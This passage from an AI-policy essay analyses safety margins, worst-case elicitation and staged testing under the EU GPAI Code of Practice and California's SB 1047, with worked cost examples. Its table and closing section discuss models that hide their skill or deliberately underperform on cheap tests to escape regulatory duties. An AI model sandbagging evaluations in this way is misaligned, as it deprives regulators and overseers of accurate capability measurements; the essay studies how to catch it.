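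The European Commission's work on interpreting the Code has covered related subjects. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should manage risk and gives a detailed checklist. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Measure 4.1 needs similar guidance, with worked examples of an adequate margin.

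One meeting between the Commission and the Code's signatories examined how to forecast when models will reach higher risk tiers, including by combining several companies' estimates, according to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A shared forecast could give a regulator v, the monthly rate of improvement needed to set the size of the margin.

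Another meeting, in July 2026, dealt with marginal-risk clauses, which concern how much risk a model adds to what is already available. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports the AI Office's position that developers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Without that limit, a developer could carefully calculate a 12-point margin and then disregard it because a competitor had released something similar.

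### California's "reasonable margin for safety"

California nearly enacted a combined rule in 2024. The March version of Senate Bill 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes it, let a developer make a "positive safety determination" only if it could rule out both that the model had a hazardous capability and that it might come close to one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications.

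If U is again the highest capability that the developer can't exclude, the exemption applied roughly when

U < R − w.

This requirement was stricter than a margin on a test score, because the developer had to allow for its own uncertainty before subtracting any margin. The developer also had to certify the result under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could still comply with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the requirements. The bill did not specify how large a "reasonable" margin had to be.

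Later drafts renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing it. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) gives two reasons. Developers had to make the assessment before training, when there was no model to test, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a "perpetual catch-22". The committee also thought that a bill based on the danger of very large models shouldn't fully exempt some of them.

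Neither reason counts against the margin itself. The timing problem was real, but the Chamber exaggerated it by claiming that the exemption prevented companies from training frontier models. Under the March version, a developer that couldn't make the determination could normally train with safeguards in place, test the finished model and then try the determination again. The legislature could have kept only the determination after training, but the amendments deleted the exemption's definition, including the margin. The bill still required developers to assess later modifications.

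The exemption had spared developers of weaker models a lot of work. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a forum post about an earlier draft, predicted that only about three organisations would need the precautions for any length of time, while the others could argue that their models were weaker than an exempt one. Zvi thought the exemption was an excellent way to handle false alarms. After the exemption was removed, every developer above the size threshold had to set up a governance programme and assess its model's risks.

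Senate Bill 53, which California later passed, relies on disclosure. Outsiders can more easily criticise methods that developers publish, but a duty to publish is much weaker than a duty to use a particular margin or match a particular adversary.

### Cheap tests first

A combined rule would be expensive if every model needed worst-case elicitation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the EU AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. At $3 million a test, elicitation for 200 models would cost $600 million.

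A staged rule would save most of that money. Every model would take a cheap, prescribed test, with its refusals removed and a wide buffer below the red line. Only models inside the buffer would go on to full elicitation, and the residual margin would then decide whether the duties apply. A model therefore takes on the duties if both

S ≥ R − b and E ≥ R − w.

With b at 25 and w at 12, the first trigger is an ordinary score of 45 and the second is an elicited score of 58. Two more invented models show what the first stage can save and what it can miss.

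| | S | First stage (45) | E | Second stage (58) | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | Goes on | 60 | Duties | 72 | Correct |
| Model B | 56 | Goes on | 57 | No duties | 60 | Correct |
| A weak model | 30 | Cleared | Not tested | – | 45 | Correct, and cheap |
| A model that hides its skill | 40 | Cleared | Not tested (would be 66) | – | 78 | Missed |

The first buffer can be wide because a false alarm at that stage leads only to a test, not to the full duties. If the cheap test costs $20,000 and 40 of the 200 models go on to the expensive one, the total is $124 million. The expensive test is still a heavy burden for a small company whose model lands inside the buffer, so the case for public testing also applies here.

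The EU Code contains several pieces of this design. One of its recitals allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Measure 1.2 provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that developers can define by time, training compute, user access and other criteria. These tests needn't meet the elicitation standard, and a worrying result leads to deeper assessment. They add scrutiny, but even a developer with good results must still complete the expensive full process before release.

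Appendix 2.2 lets developers skip some requirements, including external evaluation, for a model they can treat as "similarly safe or safer". The model must score no higher than a safe reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capability, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Developers must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. They must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information.

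The comparison with another model is a weak point. If B is the reference, A looks safer on a light benchmark because it scores 50 and B scores 56, although A is the dangerous one. The safety margin would have to exceed six points to stop A from qualifying. A staged law should instead compare the score with the red line, or at least accept as references only models that have gone through full elicitation. The Code accepts any sufficiently well-understood model that was on the market before the chapter appeared, unless there is another reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

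A reference model can also turn out to be less safe than people thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. At one point a month, six months uses up half of a 12-point margin. A staged law could require the developer to repeat the light tests immediately and allow the longer period only for the elicitation.

### Double counting

Developers may object that worst-case elicitation and a safety margin both compensate for weak testing, so using both penalizes them twice for the same uncertainty. This would be true if the law applied the original 15-point buffer to the elicited score. The trigger would then be 55, and B would take on the duties needlessly. A margin that covers only F − E avoids this because it excludes the capability that elicitation has already recovered.

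Safety margins can still accumulate elsewhere. Suppose a regulator is worried about a score of 70 but sets the red line at 65 to be safe. It then adds 10 points to the elicited score to account for an adversary with a larger computing budget, and subtracts from the red line a 12-point margin that was also meant to cover that budget. The duties now begin at a measured score of 43, which is 27 points below the level that worried the regulator.

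A law that uses both a fixed buffer and worst-case elicitation should require a written account that gives each source of error a size in points and counts it once. *safety security framework*, a METR template for company policies, ties safety margins to the level of uncertainty. In a law, this would let a developer use a smaller margin if it showed that its score had stopped rising or that another team had got the same result. The part of the margin that covers later techniques would stay, since testing today can't reduce it.

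### Who decides how much is enough?

A law that requires a margin without setting its size, or elicitation without setting a budget, leaves a lot to the developer. GovAI finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make their results hard to compare. Martino Lena argues that nobody compels companies to disclose the choices behind a result as decisions, such as what counts as conclusive or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

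The Code partly achieves this. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show them to the AI Office on request. The Office can therefore find out why a company stopped testing, but only if it asks, and the public doesn't find out. Even with full disclosure, the company would still choose the margin.

A law could set default numbers and let developers argue for others. The default might be a 12-point margin on a named test and an assumed adversary with $5 million to spend. A developer that wanted a nine-point margin would have to show why its gap was smaller, and the regulator would have to agree before the test. This would keep some of the flexibility Anthropic wanted when it gave up its sixfold buffer, but a developer that offered no evidence would get the default. The AI Office could begin by collecting the margins signatories already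 report and publishing the range without naming the companies.

### When the first test is too weak

The most serious objection is that a cheap test may clear exactly the models that need a better one. A model gets through the first stage, although full elicitation would have caught it, only if

E − S > b − w.

With the numbers above, elicitation would have to add more than 13 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests suggest that 13 points is a reasonable allowance in some cases. After the researchers removed the refusals, as the cheap test also requires, further elicitation added at most nine points on any of the four main biology tests.

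However, fine-tuning on one demonstration raised the score of one deliberately underperforming model by about 35 points, and better harnesses have raised scores on some ordinary benchmarks by more than that. A first-stage buffer of 47 points would cover the 35-point gain but not the larger ones. Even so, it would put the trigger at 23 and send all four models in the table to full elicitation.

Adding a trigger that doesn't depend on the score makes more sense. A model could go straight to the second stage if its developer used more training compute than for any model that had already passed full elicitation. This would catch a large new model that did suspiciously badly on the first-stage test, but not a small model with unusual skill in one dangerous field, or a model that became more capable through later training.

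Random checks could catch some of the models that the first stage wrongly clears. Suppose the first stage clears 160 of the 200 models, and 16 of those should have gone on to full elicitation. If the regulator picks eight of the 160 at random for full elicitation, it has about a 58% chance of finding at least one of the 16, at a cost of another $24 million. When a check finds a mistake, the regulator should widen the first-stage buffer or replace the test, and retest the models that had passed by a similar margin.
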